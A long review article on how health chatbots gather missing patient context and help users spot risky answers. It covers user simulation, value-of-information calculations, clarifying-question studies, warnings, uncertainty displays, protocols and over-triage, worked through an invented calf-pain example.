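The scripted patients were easier to diagnose than many real ones because they had memorised accurate answers and gave them whenever the chatbot asked. Their opening complaints, such as recent chest pain, also pointed towards the disease, whereas the woman's request for stretches suggests something other than hers.

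Programs that simulate users are cheaper still, because researchers can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely 31 simulated users resembled 451 people. All played customers who asked the same automated agent, running on GPT-5.2, for help with tasks such as booking a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users.

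The simulated users were too helpful. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might mention only a return and a first name. As the customer, GPT-4o wrote short messages 1 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people, and polite messages 49 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent. People were also more likely to blame the agent when they were unhappy. With simulated users, the agent therefore had to ask for less missing information and deal with fewer irritated customers.

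Zhou and colleagues used what they had learned to write instructions for one simulator to behave more like a person, and tested them on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

People and programs also judged the agent differently. A simulated user running on GPT-5.1 was much more likely than people to rate the agent as human-like and worth using again. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the test's scoring program had marked as failures. Some of those marks were probably wrong, since the program accepted only one exact outcome. But people may also have missed the agent's mistakes, just as patients can be satisfied with unsafe advice.

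Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks from the same test. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that relied on them might not notice if its chatbot served these groups badly.

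Both comparisons concern customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to medicine. The gap could well be wider in medicine, because patients, unlike a customer returning a lamp, often don't know which facts matter. Many of the experiments on split instructions and mistaken beliefs used simulated users, so their exact percentages may not apply to real people.

Training on real conversations makes simulated users more realistic. Chang and colleagues built a simulated user that, before this training, rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do with a chatbot. Training raised the correlation between its accuracy and people's on new questions from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. But the researchers first had to collect thousands of conversations with real people.

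## Designs that draw out the missing details

The woman with the calf pain could answer "Is one leg swollen?" in a few seconds, and a yes would change the advice she needs. But a chatbot can't ask about everything that might matter, because most people would leave before it finished. Its designers need to decide which questions are worth asking and find a way to get people to answer them.

### When a question is worth asking

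A question is worth asking when the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the cost of the user's time and the risk that they leave. Decision theorists call this expected gain the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a procedure for language models. In slightly simpler notation, their formula is

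VoI = Σ p(answer) × V(answer) − V(now).

V(now) is the expected result of the best advice the model could give immediately, and V(answer) is the expected result of its best advice after a particular answer. The formula weights each V(answer) by the probability of that answer, p(answer), and adds up the weighted values. The model should ask the question when VoI is greater than the cost of asking.

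The calf pain example needs invented numbers. Suppose, as before, that 10 of every 1,000 people who ask for calf stretches have a clot. Each visit to a doctor scores −20, for the time and money it takes, and each untreated clot scores −1,000. Recommending stretches to everyone would leave ten clots untreated in every 1,000 people, an average score of −10 per person. Sending everyone to a doctor would average −20. If the model has to answer now, stretches are the better advice, and V(now) is −10.

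Suppose also that 8 of the 10 people with a clot, and 99 of the 990 without a clot, would say that one leg is swollen.

| Answer | People | With a clot | Best advice | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 107 | 8 | See a doctor today | 107 × −20 = −2,140 |
| No | 893 | 2 | Stretches | 2 × −1,000 = −2,000 |

The average is now −4.14 per person, so the value of the question is −4.14 − (−10) = 5.86 points. If the question takes each person 1 point of effort, it is well worth asking.

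Some people will leave when they see a question instead of an answer. Say that 5 per cent do, that they gain nothing from the question, and that going without any advice costs them another 5 points. The net gain is then

0.95 × 5.86 − 0.05 × 5 − 1 ≈ 4.3.

With these numbers, the question would remain worth asking until about 45 per cent of people left because of it.

By the same calculation, "How much water do you drink?" has no value, because no answer would change the advice. The model's confidence is also a poor guide to when it should ask. It could correctly put the chance that the woman has no clot at 99 per cent, but a rule to ask only when confidence is below 90 per cent would skip the question about swelling. The formula also gives a reason to stop asking. After a "no", the remaining risk is about 2.2 points per person, so even a perfect question about flights couldn't gain more than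 that.

Dong and colleagues tested a procedure in which the model lists the possible situations and estimates how likely each one is. It drafts a few questions with fixed answer options and re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer. It then asks the most useful question, or gives its advice if no question would help enough to justify asking it. The tasks ranged from guessing an animal, worth 1 point, to identifying one of 15 diseases from real chats between doctors and patients, worth 10. The procedure did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

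However, it relies on the model's own probabilities, which often got worse as more facts arrived in the emergency interviews that Srirag and colleagues studied. Someone also has to decide how many unnecessary visits to a doctor are as bad as one missed clot. The scores above use 50, but a health service with long queues might choose a different number.

### Getting people to answer

Sayres and colleagues found in Google's four studies of context-seeking that even a valuable question doesn't help if the user ignores it. Context-seeking means that a model asks for missing context before or while it answers. The studies included 163 people in the United States who had health questions of their own. In the first three studies, participants tried two versions of a chatbot during one-hour interviews. The researchers used what they learned to improve a design they called Wayfinding AI.

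Study 1 involved ten people who wanted to know what was causing a symptom. One version of the chatbot answered immediately and then asked for details. The other had instructions to ask at least four clarifying questions before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked first, although their conversations with it took up to 16 turns, compared with up to 6 for the other. One participant felt more confident because "it wants to know more before jumping right into an answer". All ten answered at least one of its questions.

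Study 2 had a very different result. Its 11 participants had a wider range of questions, including how to manage a known condition, so the new version of Wayfinding AI gave an immediate answer as well as asking for details. Six people preferred it to an ordinary Google model and three preferred the ordinary model, but only one in ten directly answered its questions. The replies were long, with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Some participants didn't notice them, and others thought they were optional. One called them "rhetorical questions to consider". Yet participants said they valued long, thorough answers, so shortening the replies would have taken away something they liked.

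In Study 3, the chatbot always put its questions after its answer, and 12 people compared two layouts. One layout showed the answer and the questions in a single column, while the other moved the answer to a separate column on the right and left only the questions in the main conversation. Six people preferred two columns, and four preferred one column because they found it less confusing. Everyone wanted the answer to be visible from the start, not hidden behind a button.

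Study 4 had 130 people use both the two-column Wayfinding AI and an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for at least three minutes each. The order was random, and participants didn't know which chatbot was which. The table covers the conversations they chose to share, 119 with Wayfinding AI and 112 with Gemini.

| | Wayfinding AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First reply contained a clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
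| First reply contained no question | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Average turns, all conversations | 4.51 | 3.69 |
| Average turns, causes of symptoms | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Average turns, other topics | 3.43 | 4.44 |

The extra turns came from conversations about the causes of symptoms, where missing details matter most. For other topics, the difference in the number of turns could be due to chance. People often answered Wayfinding AI's questions, while with Gemini they were more likely to ask for more detail, change the subject or stop.

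Participants were more satisfied with Wayfinding AI on five of six measures, including helpfulness and efficiency. When they compared the two directly, they preferred it for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its fit to their situation and its understanding of their goals. But they had no clear preference for which one to use for a future question, perhaps because the extra effort cancelled out some of the benefit.

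The studies show that people will answer a chatbot's questions about their own health if they can see the questions. They don't show that the resulting advice was better, because the researchers measured satisfaction, not accuracy. Participants in the investment experiment were about equally satisfied with a chatbot that had ignored their needs. Study 4 changed both the model and the layout, so it can't show which of them got people to answer.

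In the Fitbit trial, all four chatbots that interviewed users were more accurate than the one that let users lead, which provides some of the missing evidence. Two of the four built on Wayfinding AI and chose their own questions, while the other two covered standard topics. Breda and colleagues report accuracy of 72.1 per cent for the first two and 77.5 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the Wayfinding chatbots did well even though it listed possible diagnoses at every turn instead of waiting until the end. A chatbot may therefore be able to give people the early answer many of them want and still learn enough to improve it.

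Patients will also answer a chatbot's questions in a busy hospital. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three groups, a chatbot took the patient's history before a specialist appointment and sent the doctor a report. People who used it on their own took about three and a half minutes and roughly nine turns. Their appointments averaged 3.14 minutes, against 4.41 for people who hadn't used it, and they rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 out of 5, against 3.44). Appointments were shorter across levels of education, and 15 per cent of participants had no more than primary schooling. However, these patients had a doctor who could catch the chatbot's mistakes, and the trial measured time and opinions but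 didn't measure effects on health.

### Training a model to ask

The obvious way to get questions from a model that tends to answer at once is to tell it to ask. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, found that this can make its answers worse. They turned medical exam questions into conversations between two programs. One plays a patient and has the full record. The other plays the expert and starts with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn the expert either asks the patient something or picks one of the exam's multiple-choice answers. The researchers tested several models, all now old. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on the larger set of cases:

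| What GPT-3.5 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the exam question and its options | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 45.6% |
| The same, with permission to ask questions | 42.2% |
| The same, with a separate check of its confidence | 50.2% |
| The full record | 55.8% |

Letting the models ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3 per cent, compared with having them answer from the same few facts. In most cases the models didn't ask anything. When GPT-3.5 did, it often repeated itself or asked for things that weren't in the record, and it had trouble using facts scattered through a dialogue. When the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the patient's answers as a paragraph, its accuracy rose to slightly above the level it reached without asking. Its questions had therefore produced useful facts that it used poorly.

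The best version of the system split the expert's job into steps:

1. The model writes an initial assessment, including what it doesn't yet know.
2. It rates its confidence on a five-point scale and explains the rating. It does this three times, and the system averages the results.
3. If its confidence is too low, it asks one specific question.
4. The system adds the patient's reply to the record, and the model rates its confidence again.
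5. Once it is confident enough, it answers.

Writing an explanation first helped the model choose its questions. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had listed medicines but hadn't mentioned liver disease, so it asked about yellow skin and dark urine. This version recovered about half the accuracy that GPT-3.5 had lost by starting without the full record. By the formula above, confidence is still the wrong basis for deciding whether to ask, because a model that is rightly confident the problem is a cramp would never ask about swelling.

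*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, a newer simulation study, is more encouraging about instructions. Its chatbot collected the most complete histories when it had detailed clinical instructions and reasoned before replying. The study measured how many checklist items the chatbot covered, so it doesn't show whether the extra facts led to better advice, which they failed to do for the models in MediQ.

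Other researchers change the model itself. *ALFA* (2025) trains only the part that writes the questions, then places it in the MediQ system with the other parts fixed, so any change in accuracy must come from the questions. Real consultations may not be the best material for such training. Before their hospital trial, Tao and colleagues used simulations to compare their chatbot with a version that had extra training on conversations from local clinics, and the chatbot without the extra training did better. They warn that records from overstretched clinics can teach a model the shortcuts that hurried doctors take.

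Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a model for how the whole conversation turns out. Zhang, Knox and Choi had done something similar for single questions about facts. CollabLLM extends the idea to longer tasks:

1. The model drafts several possible replies to a user's message.
2. For each draft, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns.
3. A program scores each continuation. It adds points for completing the task and for being engaging, and subtracts points for length.
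4. Further training makes the model more likely to give replies that led to high scores.

A clarifying question can score higher than an immediate answer under this system, because its score includes the better answer that follows. The penalty for length discourages the model from asking too many. After training on programming conversations, a small Llama model asked for clarification for 53 per cent of ambiguous questions on another subject, up from 16 per cent. But the share of clear questions that it answered directly, without asking for unneeded clarification, fell from 90 to 72 per cent.

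The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original Llama model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. People took longer with a version of Llama that had simply been told to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". At least one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information. These results may not carry over to the woman with the clot, because writers know what they want to say and can recognise a bad draft, while she doesn't know what her medical advice should say and can't tell if it is bad.

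### Giving models credit for asking

Developers can also include context-seeking in the tests they use to compare models. Sayres and colleagues describe HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, as a clinical review of one reply in a conversation. A model can lose points on this kind of test for recommending stretches without asking about the leg. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which grades answers to medical cases against lists of criteria, scores context-seeking as a separate theme. Even the models that did best overall, such as GPT-5.2, frequently gave advice before gathering missing information. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians suggests that later models may have improved.

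Scoring a single reply doesn't measure whether users answer the chatbot's questions. The chatbot in Google's Study 2 asked plenty of questions and might have scored well, yet almost nobody answered them. Such a score also doesn't measure whether the model would change its advice if the woman said her leg was swollen. A developer could raise the score by ending every reply with a question, even when the user had already supplied everything. A better test would continue the conversation, grade the final advice, and deduct points for questions that made no difference.

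### Following a medical protocol

Nurses who give advice by telephone follow written protocols that specify what to ask about each complaint and what to recommend after each answer. A language model can follow such a protocol too, so that clinicians choose the questions and the model only has to interpret the replies.

*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One program picks a flowchart using the person's age, sex and first message. A second reads each reply and decides whether it means yes, no or neither. A third puts the next question into friendly language. If a reply is vague or off topic, the chatbot asks again before moving on. At the end of the flowchart it recommends a level of care, and a clinician can check every step that led to it.

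The researchers tested the parts separately, on messages written by language models. The system picked the right flowchart 84.7 per cent of the time, and the right one was among its three closest matches 95.3 per cent of the time. It handled 99.1 per cent of 37,200 replies acceptably. If a flowchart took five questions and errors were independent, the chance of choosing the right chart and getting through it without a mistake would be

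0.847 × 0.991⁵ ≈ 0.81.

Most of the loss comes from choosing the flowchart, and that step could be harder with real users because the test messages came from models that had seen a description of the right flowchart. The woman describes a cramp and asks for stretches, so her message may lead to a chart that doesn't cover clots.

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) automates a different part of the nurse's job. The system starts from a note that someone has written about the call. It selects one of 314 guidelines and has GPT-5.2 answer each of the guideline's yes-or-no questions from the note. The questions run from the most urgent to the least, and the first yes determines the level of care. On 566 invented cases, the system chose the right level 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-5.2 without the guidelines. Overly urgent recommendations fell from 44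 per cent of cases to 2, and insufficiently urgent ones fell from 10 per cent to 4. GPT-5.2 reached 90 per cent accuracy when the researchers pasted the right guideline into its instructions, so most of the improvement came from having the guideline rather than from the strict procedure.

These cases suited the system unusually well. The guidelines' publisher wrote each one to test a particular question in a guideline, and the notes included the necessary details. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41 and 58 per cent. Clinical experts judged that those descriptions had too little detail to reach a decision without a clarifying question, which ALLMTS can't ask. It treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. Given the woman's chatty message as the note, it would answer "no" to questions about a long flight or the pill. The researchers are developing a version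 that can mark a fact as unknown and ask about it.

The evidence for all these designs depends heavily on who supplied the missing facts:

| Design | Who supplied the facts | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wayfinding AI, Study 4 | 130 people with their own health questions | Satisfaction and preference |
| Fitbit trial | 13,917 people with their own symptoms | Diagnosis, for the 1,228 who later reported one |
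| Hospital trial in China | 2,069 patients and carers, about two-thirds of whom used the chatbot | Length of appointments and ratings |
| CollabLLM | 201 people writing documents, plus simulated users | Satisfaction, time and quality of the result |
| MediQ | Simulated patients | Answers to exam questions |
| Flowchart system | Simulated patients | Choice of flowchart and reading of replies |
| ALLMTS | Written notes | Level of care |

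Four of the seven studies involved real users, but none of those four measured whether the questions led people to make safer health decisions.

### What asking can cost

Questions may tire people, but a few good ones may bother them less than designers fear. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations with AI agents. When both conversations had the same number of questions, annotators tended to find the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring, while the length of the questions hardly mattered. When the numbers differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5 per cent of judgements. However, the annotators were judging conversations, not seeking help themselves.

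The Fitbit trial's accuracy figures leave out anyone who started an interview and abandoned it. The trial enrolled about 40,000 people, and only 13,917 completed a conversation, though many of the others may never have had a symptom to discuss.

A question can also mislead people. A model that has already decided the woman has a cramp might ask about shoes, exercise and water, and her answers would make a cramp look even more likely. "You haven't travelled recently, have you?" encourages her to say no. A fixed set of questions reduces this risk because the model's first guess can't influence what it asks. In the Fitbit trial, the chatbots that covered standard topics were at least as accurate as those that chose their own questions, so this protection may have little downside.

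A less obvious danger is that people trust an answer more because the chatbot asked them a question first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before they saw the assistant's recommendation. One of each person's three recommendations met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they had asked, but that would arrive a week too late.

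| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Answering questions made people readier to accept both good and bad recommendations. It didn't make them noticeably worse at telling the two apart, since the acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.6 without questions and 0.7 with them. Some of that readiness was justified, because the recommendations now fitted their preferences better. But people who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of the recommendations whose mistake was in a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent of those whose mistake was elsewhere. They seem to have treated a topic as settled once they had discussed it.

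Only 17 per cent of the people who answered questions found it an extra effort, and the group as a whole was more satisfied with the assistant. This makes the satisfaction scores in Google's studies harder to interpret, since questions can raise satisfaction even when the answer that follows is wrong. The decisions in this experiment were imaginary and had nothing to do with health. Still, if a chatbot asks the woman about her calf and then recommends stretches, she could reasonably assume that it has ruled out anything serious.

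### Facts that users don't know or won't share

Users can't supply some facts, however well the chatbot asks. The woman can look at her legs, but she can't see a clot, and she may not notice a slight swelling. If only 5 of the 10 people with a clot said yes to the question about swelling, instead of 8, the question's value would fall from 5.86 points to 2.92. If people with a clot said yes only as often as everyone else, its value would be zero.

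A chatbot can at least avoid treating "I'm not sure" as a no. With the scores in the example, seeing a doctor is the better advice whenever the chance of a clot is above 2 per cent, because 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The chance of a clot is about 7.5 per cent after a yes and 0.2 per cent after a no. For someone who can't tell, it is probably between the two, so before giving advice the chatbot could suggest comparing the calves with a tape measure or ask about recent travel.

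Some users leave out a fact because they don't want to share it. A chatbot may persuade some of them by explaining why it is asking, as one of the Swedish patients implied by complaining that the triage application gave no reasons. It can also ask for less detail. For example, it could ask the woman whether anything on a short list applies to her, such as a long journey, a recent operation or a hormonal contraceptive, instead of asking whether she takes the pill. She could then say yes without saying which.

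## Designs that help users notice a risky answer

If the chatbot's questions don't bring up the flight or the pill, the woman with calf pain still gets a polished answer about stretches. Designers can add something to that answer, or add a step after the model writes it, to make her pause before following it. To be useful, these measures have to make people doubt unsafe answers more than safe ones, rather than just making them more suspicious of every answer.

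### Disclaimers and longer warnings

The easiest remedy to add is a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the chat. It applies equally to every answer, so it gives the woman no particular reason to doubt this one. Disclaimers had mixed results in Denecke and Gabarron's survey.

Longer warnings can at least reduce trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group saw only the standard one-line warning. The other four first read cards about the risks of language models, each with a sample health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the reply. Some cards covered general risks and others covered health-specific ones. Two of the groups also learned how the models work. Everyone then read the same five conversations with ChatGPT.

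Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the group with the standard line and 2.73 among people who had read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. That confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

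Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the cards helped people tell good answers from bad ones. If they didn't, lower trust would lead people to reject more good answers too. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe, users accepted 720 safe answers and 36 unsafe ones. Suppose a warning makes users more suspicious by half a standard deviation but no better at telling the answers apart (d′ stays at 1.2). They would then accept about 570 safe answers and 19 unsafe ones. The warning would lead them to reject 17 more unsafe answers, but also 150 more safe ones.

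### Saying how sure the model is

Unlike a standard disclaimer, a statement of uncertainty can vary from one answer to the next, and its wording greatly affects how often people rely on the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". Even near-synonyms differed, with "I'm pretty sure it's" at 52 per cent.

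The effect was smaller in an experiment from 2023, in which people answered difficult medical questions with an AI that was right half the time. When some of the AI's answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it 75 per cent of the time instead of 81, and their accuracy rose from 64 to 73 per cent. An impersonal version ("It's unclear, but") had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, scored 74 per cent, so even with the best wording, people who used the AI did only about as well as those who didn't. Current chatbots, however, are right far more often than this one was.

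*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted that experiment to test more detailed displays. Its 192 participants were US graduates, none with a medical job. They saw eight yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small older model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

| What people saw | Where the figures came from | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
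|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | – | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One percentage for the whole answer | The model's own estimate | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A percentage for each step of the argument | The model's own estimates, adjusted | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Red shading on doubtful words | The probability the model gave each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No display made people more accurate. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more often, the opposite of what a warning should do. Showing a percentage for each step made people check less. They opened links for 32 per cent of the questions instead of 56, and searched the web for 25 per cent instead of 34. They may have felt that the display had done the checking for them. Villavicencio and colleagues also point out that models' estimates of their own uncertainty are often too low.

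A more basic problem for the woman is that shading can't mark the missing sentence about blood clots, because all these figures describe words that are in the answer. The answer could deserve high confidence scores throughout and still leave that sentence out. The probability of a word also doesn't measure medical doubt, because a model may give "gentle" and "light" similar probabilities when either would do.

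### Sources and contradictions

Links let people check an answer against something the model didn't write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered correctly half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

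| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, wrong answers were more convincing than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten points.

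Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the second and fourth rows are the closest to ordinary use. In those rows, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by only six points, and people still accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. People who did open one when Theta was wrong found the right answer 37 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links. The people who opened links still accepted the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources also cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 47 per cent.

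Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those answers less often. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but then put Brazil's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3 per cent of the other wrong answers that had explanations. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

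Neither remedy would help the woman much. The answer she got doesn't contradict itself, and a good web page about stretching would confirm every sentence in it. A general page about calf pain might mention clots, but she would have to open it and read that far.

### Answers that state their own conditions

Suppose her answer began, "This holds only if neither leg is swollen. If one is, see a doctor today." The answer depends on the assumption that her legs look the same, and stating the condition lets her check it. She can do so by looking at her legs, without knowing anything about clots or distrusting the chatbot. A general disclaimer that the answer may contain mistakes wouldn't tell her which fact was missing.

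In the invented example for the swelling question, 107 of the 1,000 people would say that one leg is swollen, including 8 of the 10 with a clot. If everyone followed the condition, doctors would find 8 clots in 107 visits, or about one in every 13. If a disclaimer instead led 107 people to see a doctor regardless of their symptoms, about one of them would have a clot. If only half the readers checked their legs and followed the condition, doctors would still find about four clots.

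Unlike a clarifying question, a condition doesn't delay the answer, but people can skip it, and the answer can't take into account what they find. It also works only if the model includes the right condition. "Only if you have warmed up first" would be true but wouldn't help anyone notice a clot. Seeing no swelling could also falsely reassure people, because two of the ten people with clots would not notice any. And if the model attached many conditions to every answer, people would probably skim them as they do disclaimers.

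It is unclear whether laypeople would act on such conditions. None of the experiments on warnings, uncertainty or sources compared the same advice with and without a condition. The results on contradictions are only slightly encouraging. Some people noticed when part of an answer didn't fit the rest, but about 70 per cent of the time they accepted it anyway. A fair trial would give participants a case in which one leg is swollen, let them write their own messages, and randomly add a condition, a disclaimer or nothing to the reply. It would also need cases without swelling, to count how many people the condition alarmed needlessly.

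### Making people stop and think

pharmaphorum's *How good design turns conversational AI into reliable healthcare* argues that designers should add pauses where decisions carry risk, since ordinary healthcare has pauses and second opinions built in. Researchers call devices of this kind cognitive forcing functions. They might make users wait for the AI's answer, or commit to an answer of their own before seeing it. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which such devices reduced over-reliance on AI, though the effects varied between tasks and users.

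The German triage trial used one version of this, but everyone chose a level of care before reading the advice, so the trial can't show whether choosing first helped.

What people do during the pause probably matters more than its length. If the woman had to wait ten seconds, she could reread five true sentences but would learn nothing new. If she had to write down her own explanation first, she would write "cramp", and might then be more attached to it. Having her compare her calves before the stretches appear would be much more useful, because she could learn something new. Turning the condition into a task makes it harder to skip, but takes up the time of everyone who really does have a cramp. If a chatbot did this for every question, people would soon learn to click through, so designers would have to save it for complaints that can have a dangerous cause.

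### A second model or a person

Draelos and colleagues found that chatbots often fail on different questions, so a second model could check the first one's answer and warn the user when it finds a problem. Suppose this checker flags 80 per cent of unsafe answers and 10 per cent of safe ones. At ChatGPT-5.5's rate of major safety errors on the lung questions, 33 per 1,000 answers, the checker would flag about 26 unsafe answers and 97 safe ones. Nearly four in five warnings would be false alarms, and that proportion would grow as the first model improved, unless the checker improved too.

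A checker would also get the same text as the first model, which doesn't mention the flight or the pill. If it only looked for false statements, it would pass the answer the woman received. It would have to identify unstated facts that could make the advice dangerous, and its most useful output would be a condition on the advice or a question for the user.

A person can find out things that no model can get from the text. Denecke and Gabarron recommend that chatbots escalate automatically when a user describes a red flag, and that their warnings name the symptom. The World Economic Forum's *The trust gap* (2025) argues for checkpoints where a clinician can verify or override the AI, mainly to earn patients' trust. These are proposals, and the hospital trial in China, in which a chatbot passed its report to a specialist, didn't measure effects on health.

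Automatic escalation depends on the chatbot recognising the danger and on someone being available to take over. A request for "calf cramp stretches" would not trigger it. Responsibility for any harm is also unclear. BMJ Future Health (2026) cites a survey by the World Health Organization's European office, in which only four of 50 member states had standards on who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Liability is even less clear when a patient follows a chatbot's advice and no clinician is involved.

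### What caution costs

Most of these remedies push people towards a doctor, and chatbots often do that too much already. Some unnecessary visits are to emergency departments, where they make seriously ill people wait longer.

Better instructions to the model can reduce this excess. Kopka and Feufel, in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026), took ideas from research on how people make good decisions with incomplete information. They wrote two prompts:

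- The "recognition-primed" prompt tells the model to ask whether the situation matches a typical case, take the usual decision for such a case, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work.
- The "data-frame" prompt tells the model to form an interpretation, look for details that don't fit it, and consider alternatives.

They compared these with an ordinary prompt on ten ChatGPT models, running each of the 45 real descriptions from Kopka's earlier comparison ten times.

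| Correct advice | Ordinary prompt | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 cases | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| Emergency (2 cases) | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Doctor's appointment (30 cases) | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Manageable at home (13 cases) | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |

The improvement came almost entirely from problems that people could manage at home. Across all three prompts, the advice was still too urgent in 88 per cent of the errors. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the newest model, gained little or nothing, scoring 52.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt and 53.1 and 51.8 per cent with the other two.

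The study included too few emergencies, only two, to show that the prompts are safe. With the recognition-primed prompt, four answers out of 200 were not urgent enough for an emergency, compared with none for the ordinary prompt. The recognition-primed prompt could be a poor choice for the woman in particular, because her message matches a typical cramp. The data-frame prompt suits her better, since it makes the model look for what doesn't fit, such as a leg that feels "a bit strange". Kopka and Feufel measured the models' accuracy without having anyone read the advice, and left its effect on users' decisions for future research.

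The drawbacks of caution are greatest for people who have no other source of help. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, reports that one in seven people in the UK ask a chatbot instead of seeing their GP, and that a quarter of those do so because of waiting times. For that quarter, "consult a doctor" is advice they have already found hard to follow. Rowe argues that warnings about AI's mistakes leave out those of the existing system, where 10 to 15 per cent of diagnoses in primary care are wrong and people die because of delays.

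The comparison between a GP's error rate and a chatbot's is fair but limited, because the two rates come from different patients and problems, and a GP can examine the leg. It is also a better argument against vague warnings than against specific ones. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help someone facing a three-week wait, but "if one leg is swollen, you need to see someone today" gives them a reason to ask for an urgent appointment.

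### Teaching users or changing the product

Another approach is to teach people to use chatbots well. Flashman (2026) argues for this in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, written on behalf of Patient Safety Learning, a British organisation that works to reduce harm in healthcare. Patients now ask chatbots questions they once asked Google, and use them to prepare for appointments and to question their treatment. Flashman accepts that teaching people to use commercial products isn't the health service's job and that it has no obvious mandate to do it. But he argues that the public needs to learn to use these products well because patients will use them anyway.

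Flashman also raises a privacy problem with any such lesson. Up to 1.5 million people opted out of Care.data, an English programme for sharing health records that closed in 2016. Yet patients now paste test results and medication lists into chatbots, and few seem to ask where the information goes. A lesson that encourages people to give more context would also have to teach them what they might prefer to keep private.

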